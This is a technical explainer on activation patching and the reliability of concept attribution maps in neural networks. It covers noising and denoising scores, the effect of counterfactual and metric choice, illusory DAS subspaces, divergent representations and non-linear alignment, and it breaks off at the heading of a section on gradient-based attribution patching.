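# Reliability of Concept Attribution Maps under Activation Patching

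## What is activation patching, and how does it produce a map of concepts?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces one part of its internal state with the value that part had on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks through their internal parts. Its logic comes from causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys interpretability research on language models in terms of causal mediation.

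Other names for activation patching include causal tracing, resample ablation and interchange intervention. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) propose treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, and they note that other papers also use the first term for cruder operations, such as setting an activation to zero. Swapping activations between two real inputs changes only what differs between them, so the experimenter can choose what to test, whereas zeroing an activation removes all the information it carries.

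Each patch yields one number, so patching many parts of the network in turn, for several concepts, gives a table called a concept attribution map. The table has a row for each concept and a column for each part of the network or each position in the input. Researchers usually assume that the part with the highest number in a row carries that concept. Whether they are right depends on how the numbers were produced.

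### Concepts, components and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, this vector is the first term of a running sum, the residual stream. Each layer of the network has two blocks, an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Each block reads the current sum, computes a new vector from it and adds the result back. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update for layer $l$ as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

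$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attn}^{l}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{mlp}^{l}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely next token.

The attention block is a sum of separate attention heads, which bring information from other positions in the text to the current one. The MLP block processes each position separately, and a neuron is one of the intermediate numbers it computes. Researchers also train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A component is any part that an experimenter can patch: a head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a learned feature. Its activation is the value it takes on a particular input. GPT-2 small, a 2019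 OpenAI model that researchers in the field still commonly study, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

A concept is a property of the input that a person can name and that the network may represent, such as "the subject is plural". The network's components are not labeled with concepts. But if two inputs differ only in the concept, a component that does not respond to the concept has the same activation on both, so swapping them has no effect.

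### One experiment, step by step

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates and found that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. They then traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some of these detect that a name has occurred twice. The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) steer later heads away from the repeated name, and three name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Two negative name mover heads make the right answer less likely. Later researchers have checked their own maps against these 26 heads.

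The experiment begins with two prompts, the original sentence above and a counterfactual. A suitable counterfactual is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should end in "John". Much of the literature calls the two prompts clean and corrupted. They differ in one word and have the same number of tokens, so every position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

The experimenter runs the network on both prompts and stores the activations, then repeats one of the runs with a single change. To patch head 9.9 in the run on the original prompt, for example, the experimenter lets the network compute normally up to layer 9, then replaces that head's output with its stored output from the counterfactual run. All later components compute from the altered residual stream.

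To read the result, the experimenter needs one number per run. The usual choice is the logit difference, here

$$Y = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}).$$

The two names keep this order in every run, so $Y$ should be positive on the original prompt and negative on the counterfactual one. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

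Write $x$ for the original prompt, $x'$ for the counterfactual prompt, and $Y(x;\, c \leftarrow x')$ for the output on $x$ when component $c$ has its activation from $x'$. Patching can go in either direction, which gives two scores:

$$\text{noising score:} \quad N(c) = Y(x) - Y(x;\, c \leftarrow x')$$

$$\text{denoising score:} \quad D(c) = Y(x';\, c \leftarrow x) - Y(x')$$

The noising score measures how much of the original behaviour disappears when one component is set to its counterfactual value. The denoising score measures how much of that behaviour returns when one component in the counterfactual run is set to its original value. Either score can be normalised by dividing it by the difference $Y(x) - Y(x')$. A normalised score of 0 means that the patch had no effect on the output, and 1 means that the patch alone moved the output from one prompt's value to the other's.

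In an invented example, the logit difference is 3.5 on the original prompt and −3.5 on the counterfactual, a gap of 7. If patching a head's counterfactual activation into the original run lowers the logit difference to 2.1, the head's noising score is 1.4, or 0.20 after dividing by the gap. If patching its original activation into the counterfactual run raises the logit difference from −3.5 to −2.8, its denoising score is 0.7, or 0.10 after the same division. Scores can also be negative, and the negative name movers are the usual example.

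Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary for the behaviour and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. They warn against treating the two as symmetric, because a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) write in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that noising is now the default for ranking components.

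### From single scores to a map

Repeating the third run for every component fills one row of the map. For the heads of GPT-2 small, this takes 144 patched runs per prompt pair, plus the two stored runs. The result from a single pair could be a fluke, so researchers average over many, and 500 pairs take 73,000 runs. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of components, so researchers often use gradient estimates instead of real patches in large models. A second concept needs its own set of prompt pairs and gives a second row.

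A small invented network shows what such a map ought to look like. It has three components, h1, h2 and h3, and two concepts, A and B. Suppose that the true effects are known:

| | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Concept B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

Component h1 carries concept A and h2 carries concept B. An attribution is clean if, for every concept, the components that carry it score above all others. Here, h1 must score highest in the top row and h2 in the bottom row. The small entries need not be zero or accurate. A measured map with 1.6, 0.7 and 0.4 in the top row would be wrong in every cell of that row, but the row would still be clean. Normalising a row doesn't affect whether it is clean, because dividing every entry by the same positive number preserves their order.

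In a real network, only the measured scores are available, not the true effects. Suppose that measurement error lowers the correct component's score by 0.5 and raises its strongest rival's by 0.7. In row A, h1 falls to 1.5 and h2 rises to 1.0, so the correct component still has the highest score. In row B, h2 falls to 1.0 and h3 rises to 1.1, so the map assigns concept B to the wrong component. Together, the errors shift the scores by 1.2 in the rival's favor. This changes only row B because the true gap between the correct component and its strongest rival, called the margin, is 1.7 for concept A but only 1.1 for concept B.

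### What the prompt pair changes

Some differences between maps are not errors at all. A patch can only trace what differs between the two prompts, so a different counterfactual asks about a different property. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds where the network keeps track of the language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark. They also list possible changes to the IOI sentence, which look like this for Mary and John:

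| Names in the counterfactual | What has changed | What the patches trace |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Bob | The names, in the same pattern | Where the network represents the names |
| Mary and John … Mary | The right answer and its position | Value and position of the indirect object |
| John and Mary … Mary | The right answer, but not its position | Value of the indirect object alone |
| Mary and John … Alice | No name occurs twice | Whether a name is repeated |
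| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All names, and the repetition | All components relevant to the task |

An experiment in Zhang and Nanda (2023), *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, shows how much the choice of counterfactual can change the results. They computed denoising scores for the heads of GPT-2 small, averaged over 500 IOI prompts, and counted a head as found if its score lay two standard deviations from the mean. When the counterfactual replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they found five helpful heads using the logit difference (5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9), of which only 9.9 is a name mover. When the counterfactual instead replaced the first mention of each name with a random one, the helpful heads were the three name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and the S-inhibition heads were no longer on the list. Only 9.9 was on both lists of helpful heads, even though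 the network, task, metric and direction of patching were the same.

Both lists are correct, but they measure different things. The first counterfactual keeps the pair of names and changes which one is repeated, while the second changes the names themselves. A researcher who labelled both rows "indirect object" would seem to have two contradictory maps of one concept, but only because the label was too loose.

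The results also depend on how researchers produce the counterfactual. Some early studies added Gaussian noise to the vectors of the key tokens instead of writing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping in a similar word. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as the peak from word swaps. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, word swaps gave the sharper peak.

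Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that noise puts the network into states it never enters in normal use. On ordinary IOI prompts, the name movers give 58% of their attention to the right name. After a word swap, they keep this pattern with the two names' roles exchanged. After noise, they give 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference under word swaps but only about half of it under noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it was enough for them to recommend word swaps wherever a suitable word exists.

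### What the metric changes

Many early studies measured a patch's effect by the change in the original answer's probability, which seems more natural than a difference of logits. This measure can miss harmful heads because probability cannot fall below zero. In the word-swap experiment, the counterfactual run gave the original answer a probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The threshold for detecting a harmful head was a drop of about 0.027. Head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, scored −0.022 and was missed. The logit difference has no floor, and using it identified both negative name movers.

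Probability also distorts the size of effects. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The main argument for using the logit difference is that the residual stream is a sum, so a component that adds a fixed amount to it changes the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. Taking a difference also cancels the effect of any component that favours all names equally. Such a component helps predict that a name comes next, but not which name.

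Changing the metric can reverse the order within a row. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers at every token position in the factual recall task and compared the last token of the subject with the middle ones. When they used noise as the corruption method, the last token's total effect was 1.74 times that of the middle tokens measured by probability, but 0.77 times measured by logit difference. The fact therefore appears mainly at the end of the subject on the probability map and mainly in the middle on the logit difference map.

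The logit difference also has a weakness in denoising. The counterfactual run strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the network tends to lower that answer's logit. This raises the score even though the patch has restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the two logits separately. They also suggest computing several metrics, which takes almost no extra compute once the runs are done, and giving the logit difference the most weight where the metrics disagree.

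### One layer or several

Some studies patch a sliding window of adjacent layers together, often because single layers show little effect. Zhang and Nanda compared the joint effect of patching each window with the sum of the effects of patching its layers one at a time. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, again with noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the joint effect peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of three, five and ten layers. The single-layer map had only a weak peak, around layer 15.

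The sharp peak in a window map is therefore partly a result of patching several layers at once. The layers may jointly produce an effect that none produces alone, or the window may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between the patched layers. Either way, a column in the map no longer represents a single component. In the three-component example, if the effects of h2 and h3 on concept B simply add, their joint score would be 1.9, but that score would not show that h2 accounts for 1.5 of it. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only when the individual effects are small.

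### Practice in 2026

Zhang and Nanda worked with models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by present standards, but their procedure is still the one in use, including well outside language. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) survey current methods in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* and demonstrate patching on a network that classifies sounds. They ran the network on recordings of a vacuum cleaner and of rain, then copied the MLP activations from the vacuum cleaner run into the rain run, one layer at a time. Patching the first MLP layer raised the logit for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the network's answer. Patching the second or third layer alone also changed the answer.

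Normalised scores are common too. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score a chatbot's answers during training, uses noising by default and scales its results so that 1.0 means the patch has completely removed the model's preference. Some researchers now report both noising and denoising scores. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) does this for each block of a network that analyses galaxies. The two scores agree for the first block but diverge for the later ones, where noising a single block removes at most 3.6% of the difference between the runs.

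Results still depend on the choice of prompts, which Cirillo and colleagues list among the field's open problems. A component that looks responsible for a behaviour on one set of inputs may have a negligible effect on another. They also note that a small shift in the threshold for counting a component as part of the mechanism can change which components are included. As a partial remedy, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends repeating the patches on prompt families held back from the first analysis and adding control patches on unrelated parts of the network.

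## How can a patch target one concept, and when does its effect mislead?

The patches described so far replace a component's whole activation, which often changes more than the concept being studied. An MLP layer of GPT-2 small computes 3,072 numbers at each position, enough to represent many concepts at once, and a patch changes all of those concepts that differ between the two prompts. For example, swapping the second "John" for "Mary" in the IOI sentence changes both the right answer and its position. A narrower patch replaces only the part of the activation that represents one concept.

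To target one concept, an experimenter must first find the part that the network uses for that concept. Experimenters usually search for a part that changes the output as intended when patched. But a part can pass this test even if the network does not use it for the concept.

### Directions, subspaces and features

Many researchers assume that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original prompt, $a'$ its activation on the counterfactual prompt, and $v$ a vector of length 1. The dot product $v \cdot a$ measures how far $a$ extends along $v$. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, define patching along $v$ by a formula that reads, in this notation:

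$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + (v \cdot a' - v \cdot a)\,v$$

The patched activation has its counterfactual value along $v$ and keeps its original value in every perpendicular direction. Suppose $a = (3, 1)$ and $a' = (1, 5)$. Patching along $v = (1, 0)$ replaces the first coordinate and gives $(1, 1)$. Patching along the slanted direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ gives $(4.2, 2.6)$, whose first coordinate is larger than on either prompt, so the patch has created a state that neither prompt produces. The formula uses $v$ both to read the difference between the prompts and to write that difference into the activation.

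Some concepts need more than one direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace, a set of directions that the patch replaces together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the patch as

$$a_{\text{patched}} = W^{-1}\big((I - D)\,W a + D\,W a'\big)$$

Here $W$ is an invertible matrix that changes the coordinates, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the concept's coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The patch converts both activations to the new coordinates, swaps the concept's coordinates, and converts back. If $W$ is a rotation and $D$ selects one coordinate, this reduces to the unit-vector patch.

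To train $W$, the experimenter writes a simple causal model of the task. For IOI, the causal model might first compute whether the repeated name comes first or second, and then return the other name. It predicts what the answer should be if only that intermediate value changed. Gradient descent adjusts $W$ to make patched runs give the predicted answers, while the network's weights stay fixed. The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the percentage of patched runs on new prompt pairs that give the predicted answer.

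A sparse autoencoder supplies candidate directions without a separate search for each concept. Its encoder turns an activation into a list of coefficients, one per feature, and its decoder assigns each feature a direction. To patch feature $j$, the experimenter computes its coefficient $f_j$ on both prompts and adds the difference along the feature's decoder direction $d_j$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + \big(f_j(a') - f_j(a)\big)\,d_j$$

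Adding only the difference preserves whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The encoder measures the concept and the patch changes it along the decoder direction, but the formula doesn't require the two to match. If two concepts' directions are not perpendicular, a patch for one also shifts the other, a problem known as overlap.

### Maps over input positions

The columns of a map can also be positions in the input. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) presents such maps for vision transformers, which cut an image into square tiles and treat each tile as a token. An extra classification token gathers information from the tiles and determines the score for each class. A row of the map shows which tiles contain the evidence for a class such as "cat".

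The CAAP method starts from a blank image. For each tile, it inserts that tile's activations from the real image, along with those of its immediate neighbours, into the run on the blank image. The tile's score is the output for the target class after this patch. This is a denoising score without the blank image's own output subtracted. That output is the same for every tile, so subtracting it would not change the ranking.

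The patch covers about the first two thirds of the network's layers. In the early layers, tiles mainly exchange information with other tiles of the same object. After the middle layers, they increasingly take in information from the background, and a tile's activation reflects its own location less. Inserting the tile's pixels into a blank image would miss the earlier exchange, while deleting the tile from the real image could miss evidence that is also present in other tiles. CAAP computes all scores in one pass by giving each tile its own classification token, which attends to that tile's real activations and blank ones everywhere else.

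Izadi and colleagues tested the maps on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They removed pixels in order of importance and recorded how fast the class score fell, then started from a blurred image and recorded how fast it rose as they revealed the same pixels. A good map gives a low area under the deletion curve and a high area under the insertion curve. The differences between the two areas were:

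| Network | CAAP | Best of nine other methods |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.75 | 22.79 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.52 | 30.97 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 36.98 | 28.51 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.28 | 35.77 |

The reported uncertainties are around one point, so CAAP's lead on three networks and its deficit on the fourth are both clear. The test checks the order of the pixels within one row, not whether a tile carries one concept more than another.

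*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different part of the problem, namely what a position map should explain. A common starting point is a concept vector, a single direction that represents a concept across a whole dataset. Each token's score is the dot product of its activation with this vector. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the same region scored high for both "animal" and "person", although the photograph contained no person. On the image dataset OpenSurfaces, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it. Yet most images that contained the concept had at least one token above that threshold.

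Goldberg and colleagues call the tokens above a high, concept-specific threshold SuperActivators. Their explanation is an attention head that reads the concept direction and writes it back. If token $i$ has score $s_i$, such a head changes it to

$$s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij} s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(\gamma s_i s_j)$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are the strengths of writing and reading, and the softmax turns the products into attention weights that sum to 1. High-scoring tokens attend most to other high-scoring tokens and so gain the most. Suppose that 28 tokens score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, with $\lambda = \gamma = 1$. After one layer, the scores are about 0.10, 1.46 and 3.30. The gap at the top has grown from 1 to 1.84 and the gap below it only to 1.36. With enough layers, attention would settle on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences among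 the high scorers would fade, but real networks end before that happens.

They then used only these tokens to decide whether a concept was present in an image or text. With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, this method beat the best alternative on all six datasets by 6 to 14 points of F1, which combines precision and recall. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, its F1 was 0.83, against 0.69 for asking the model directly. Detection got worse when they included tokens beyond the top 5–10% of in-concept scores.

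Taking the attribution target from the SuperActivators of the image or text at hand, instead of from the global concept vector, produced heatmaps that matched human-labelled regions better and were more faithful to the model. The detection scores alone would not establish a causal role, since a token can resemble a concept vector without affecting the output. They do suggest that a patching experiment should measure its effect on a few strong tokens, because averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal.

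### A direction that passes the test without carrying the concept

Patching along $v$ changes the output only if the activation differs between the prompts along $v$ and a change along $v$ affects later computation. A direction that carries the concept meets both conditions. Makelov and colleagues showed that a search can also find a direction that meets both by adding two unrelated directions, each of which meets only one.

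A two-dimensional example shows how a patch's effect can mislead. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation varies with the concept but is causally disconnected, meaning that no later component uses it. The second coordinate affects the output but is dormant, meaning that it has the same value on every prompt. Let the activation be $(1, 0)$ on the original prompt and $(-1, 0)$ on the counterfactual, and let the logit difference be $Y = 3 + 4a_2$, where $a_2$ is the second coordinate. Both prompts give $Y = 3$.

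Patching the first coordinate gives $(-1, 0)$ and leaves $Y$ at 3. Patching the second changes nothing, and patching the whole activation gives $(-1, 0)$ again. Now patch along the diagonal, $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2})$:

$$v \cdot a' - v \cdot a = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} = -\sqrt{2}, \qquad a_{\text{patched}} = (1, 0) - \sqrt{2}\,v = (0, -1)$$

The logit difference falls from 3 to −1 and the answer flips, because the patch adds half of the difference in the disconnected coordinate to the dormant one. For a direction at angle $\theta$ to the first axis, the amount added to the dormant coordinate is proportional to $\sin 2\theta$, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search that maximises the effect on the output will therefore favour an equal mixture of the two coordinates.

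Patching a direction the network doesn't normally use can have the same effect as patching the one it does. Makelov and colleagues built a network with three hidden neurons that outputs its input $x$. The neurons take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output adds twice the second neuron to the third, so normally only the third neuron carries the input to the output. Patching that neuron from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives an output of 5. Patching along the sum of the first two neurons' directions instead gives the hidden state $(3, 2, 1)$ and also an output of $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. An experimenter cannot tell from the output alone which direction the network normally uses.

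MLP layers in transformers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, a matrix reduces the layer's 3,072 numbers to 768 before they enter the residual stream. The matrix's nullspace therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changing the activation within it has no effect on anything later.

### The result on indirect object identification

Makelov and colleagues tested whether this happens in a trained network by looking for the position signal in IOI. This signal indicates whether the repeated name came first or second, and it passes from the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 to the name movers. The two prompts differ only in the order of names in the first sentence, "Mary and John" or "John and Mary", and the right answer is "Mary" in both. If a patch moves only the position signal, the name movers should copy the wrong name.

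Both prompts have a logit difference of about 3.5, so dividing by the gap between them would make no sense. Makelov and colleagues instead divided the noising score by the original logit difference. On this scale, a value above 100% means the patched network favours the wrong name on average. They used DAS to find one direction in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream after layer 8.

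| Activation replaced | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP, whole | −8% | 0.0% |
| Layer 8 MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

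The MLP direction follows the two-dimensional pattern. Patching the whole layer slightly helps the network, but patching one direction inside it removes almost half the logit difference. Most of that effect disappears without the direction's disconnected part, which lies in the nullspace. The disconnected and connected parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the theory predicts. The residual stream direction loses little of its effect without its disconnected part, which here means the part that the three name movers' queries do not read. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention between the names, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions.

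Overfitting does not explain the result, since the test prompts used names, objects, places and templates that were absent from the search. The restriction to one dimension does not explain it either, since the effect was slightly stronger with 100-dimensional subspaces. The researchers found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the existence of such a direction is little evidence of what the layer has learned.

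Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers between a component that writes a concept into the residual stream and one that reads it. In a map whose columns are learned directions, each of these layers could receive a high score even though it plays no part in how the model uses the concept.

They found a stronger version in factual recall with GPT-2 XL. Patching along learned MLP directions could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when the disconnected part was removed, and patching the whole layer had almost no effect. They showed that such a patch is nearly equivalent to a small edit of the layer's weights. This may explain why researchers had been able to change a fact by editing layers where it did not seem to be stored.

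### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as discoveries about how networks distribute information. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and some of that variation can lie along directions that later layers ignore. A faithful representation can therefore have a disconnected part too.

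Their counterexample is the three-neuron network. The third neuron's direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, which Makelov and colleagues call faithful, splits into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a connected part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with the connected part alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the intended change, so the faithful direction counts as illusory by this test.

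The counterexample depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula requires a length of 1, and the connected part has a length of about 0.45. When rescaled to length 1, it produces the full change to 5, contrary to the prediction in a footnote of the reply that rescaling makes the loss worse. Even with rescaling, the toy network is too small for the test to separate the two cases. Only one direction in its hidden layer affects the output, so the connected part of the illusory direction, once rescaled, is the same vector and also passes. In GPT-2 small's MLP layer, where 768 dimensions reach the residual stream, a learned direction can fail the test, as the fall from 46.7% to 13.5% shows.

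Wu and colleagues also question the size of the IOI effect. Patching the MLP direction flipped 4.2% of answers in a network that solves 91.6% of the examples, whereas their own studies routinely find much higher accuracies, around 85% in one case. They interpret 4% as a failure to find anything. They add that a ratio of logit differences can mislead, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the logit difference without having a meaningful effect.

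That warning is sound in general but applies less strongly here, because the original odds were not close to even. Removing 46.7% of a logit difference of 3.5 cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that components often share a signal, and that three components with effects of this size would together flip the answer.

The criticism of the factual recall experiment is harder to answer. In that experiment, DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts, and the direction was then tested on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction need only represent "return the other answer", and that many directions could do this. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) themselves write that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger,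 a developer of DAS, is an author of both that version and Wu and colleagues' reply.

The two groups agree on where the position signal lies. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Tracing the signal through the layer, they found 11% in the residual stream before it, 48% in the output of the attention block, and 69% afterwards. Each head in layer 8 gave 0% on its own. Heads 8.6 and 8.10, which earlier work had singled out, had the largest effect when left out of the full set, but the two alone gave less than 20%. A map with one column per head would therefore have shown no effect for a concept that the attention block as a whole carries.

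There is still dispute over what counts as part of the mechanism. One could argue that the MLP contains two real representations of position that normally cancel, and that the patch disturbs only one of them. Makelov and colleagues concede that their evidence does not strictly exclude this, but they consider it unlikely because it would require near-perfect cancellation in layer after layer. They advise searching in the residual stream, which every signal at that position must pass through, and supporting the result with evidence beyond the effect on the output. The drawback for making maps is that a direction in the residual stream does not identify the component that wrote it.

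### Activations that the network never produces

In the two-dimensional example, the patched state $(0, -1)$ lies off the line that contains all natural activations. Grant and colleagues call such states divergent representations and treat them as a general problem. Even a simple patch that replaces one coordinate with its value from another natural activation can create them. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes always contain the results of such patches.

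They then compared natural and altered activations for three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and DAS. The first two tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured the distance between sets of activations with the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that turns one set into the other. All three methods moved activations further from the natural set than natural activations were from one another. The autoencoder test covered only reconstruction, with no features patched.

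Divergence does not always invalidate a conclusion. If the added vector lies in the nullspace of the next weight matrix, the matrix's output does not change. Divergence is also harmless if later layers respond only to the sign of a coordinate and the patch changes only its size. Whether divergence matters depends on the claim, because a vector that has no effect on the final output can still change an intermediate layer, which would undermine a claim about that layer.

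The harmful cases involve hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on all natural inputs but become active under the patch. Grant and colleagues constructed a network with three hidden neurons, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the neurons' outputs is positive. Each class has two natural states, and the third neuron outputs zero on all four. The experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to each class B state. The network then assigns both to class A, so the patch appears to work, but in one of the two cases the whole effect comes from the third neuron, which plays no role in recognising natural members of class A.

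As a check, Grant and colleagues projected the patched states back onto the region spanned by class A's natural states, and the effect disappeared. They take this as confirmation that divergence caused the effect. The check is not that clear, because both patched states land on the average of the two natural class A states, and this average has a score of zero. Since the network does not classify even this midpoint as class A, states in the region between natural states can't be assumed to behave like natural ones.

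A patch can also appear harmless in every context tested but change the output in an untested one. In an extended version of the network, a patched state gives class A when a context value is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. Without the patch, class C never appears for context values below 1. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would miss the change, and no experimenter can test every context.

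The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is an extra term in the training of DAS. For each patch, they collect natural activations from inputs that already have the intended combination of concept values, and average them into a target $h_{\text{CL}}$, the counterfactual latent vector. The extra term penalises distance from the target and rewards pointing in the same direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a_{\text{patched}} - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(a_{\text{patched}}, h_{\text{CL}})$$

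In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight reduced divergence without lowering the IIA. On artificial data with two known concept dimensions, training only on a version of the term restricted to the concept's own subspace, instead of the usual DAS objective, cut the earth mover's distance along those dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007. The IIA was above 99% with both objectives. The directions learned with the restricted term also transferred better to classes outside the training set. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes.

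The transfer result comes only from artificial data. The method also needs labelled inputs for every combination of concept values, and it reduces all divergence, including harmless divergence. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that less divergence does not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. They recommend reporting how far patches move activations outside the nullspace and repeating the patches in varied contexts. The same measurement would be useful for CAAP, since no photograph gives a network one real tile surrounded by blank ones.

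### Maps that can fit any algorithm

All the DAS experiments above use a linear change of coordinates. Some concepts may not lie along straight directions, so a natural extension of DAS replaces the matrix $W$ with any invertible function $\phi$, such as a second neural network. The experimenter then applies $\phi$ to both activations, swaps the concept's coordinates and applies $\phi^{-1}$.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm if there is no limit on $\phi$. Two of these assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations, so each activation still contains everything about its input, and that every output can be reached from some activation. A sufficiently flexible $\phi$ can then make the patch succeed by solving the task itself.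 It computes the algorithm's variables and, after the swap, returns an activation that leads to the required answer.

Their experiments support this. With non-linear maps, they reached an IIA of 100% on IOI in untrained language models with random weights. They also aligned the smallest Pythia models with an IOI algorithm, although these models cannot do the task. In a simpler task of comparing pairs of objects, linear maps made the first layer look easier to align than later ones. That difference between layers, which is the information an attribution map is supposed to provide, disappeared with more powerful maps.

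Restricting $\phi$ to linear functions avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that the network represents concepts linearly, and there is growing evidence that some concepts are not represented that way. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. They did find that simpler maps were enough for a perfect alignment as training went on, which suggests where to look for one. An IIA is therefore informative only together with the class of maps allowed in the search and the score that the same class reaches on a network that cannot do the task.

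## When do fast gradient estimates match real patches?

Exact patching needs a separate run for every entry in the map, so a map with a column for every neuron or learned feature can need millions of runs. Attribution patching replaces those runs with one gradient calculation that covers all components. It only estimates the patching scores, and its errors can rank the wrong component first.

### The first-order estimate

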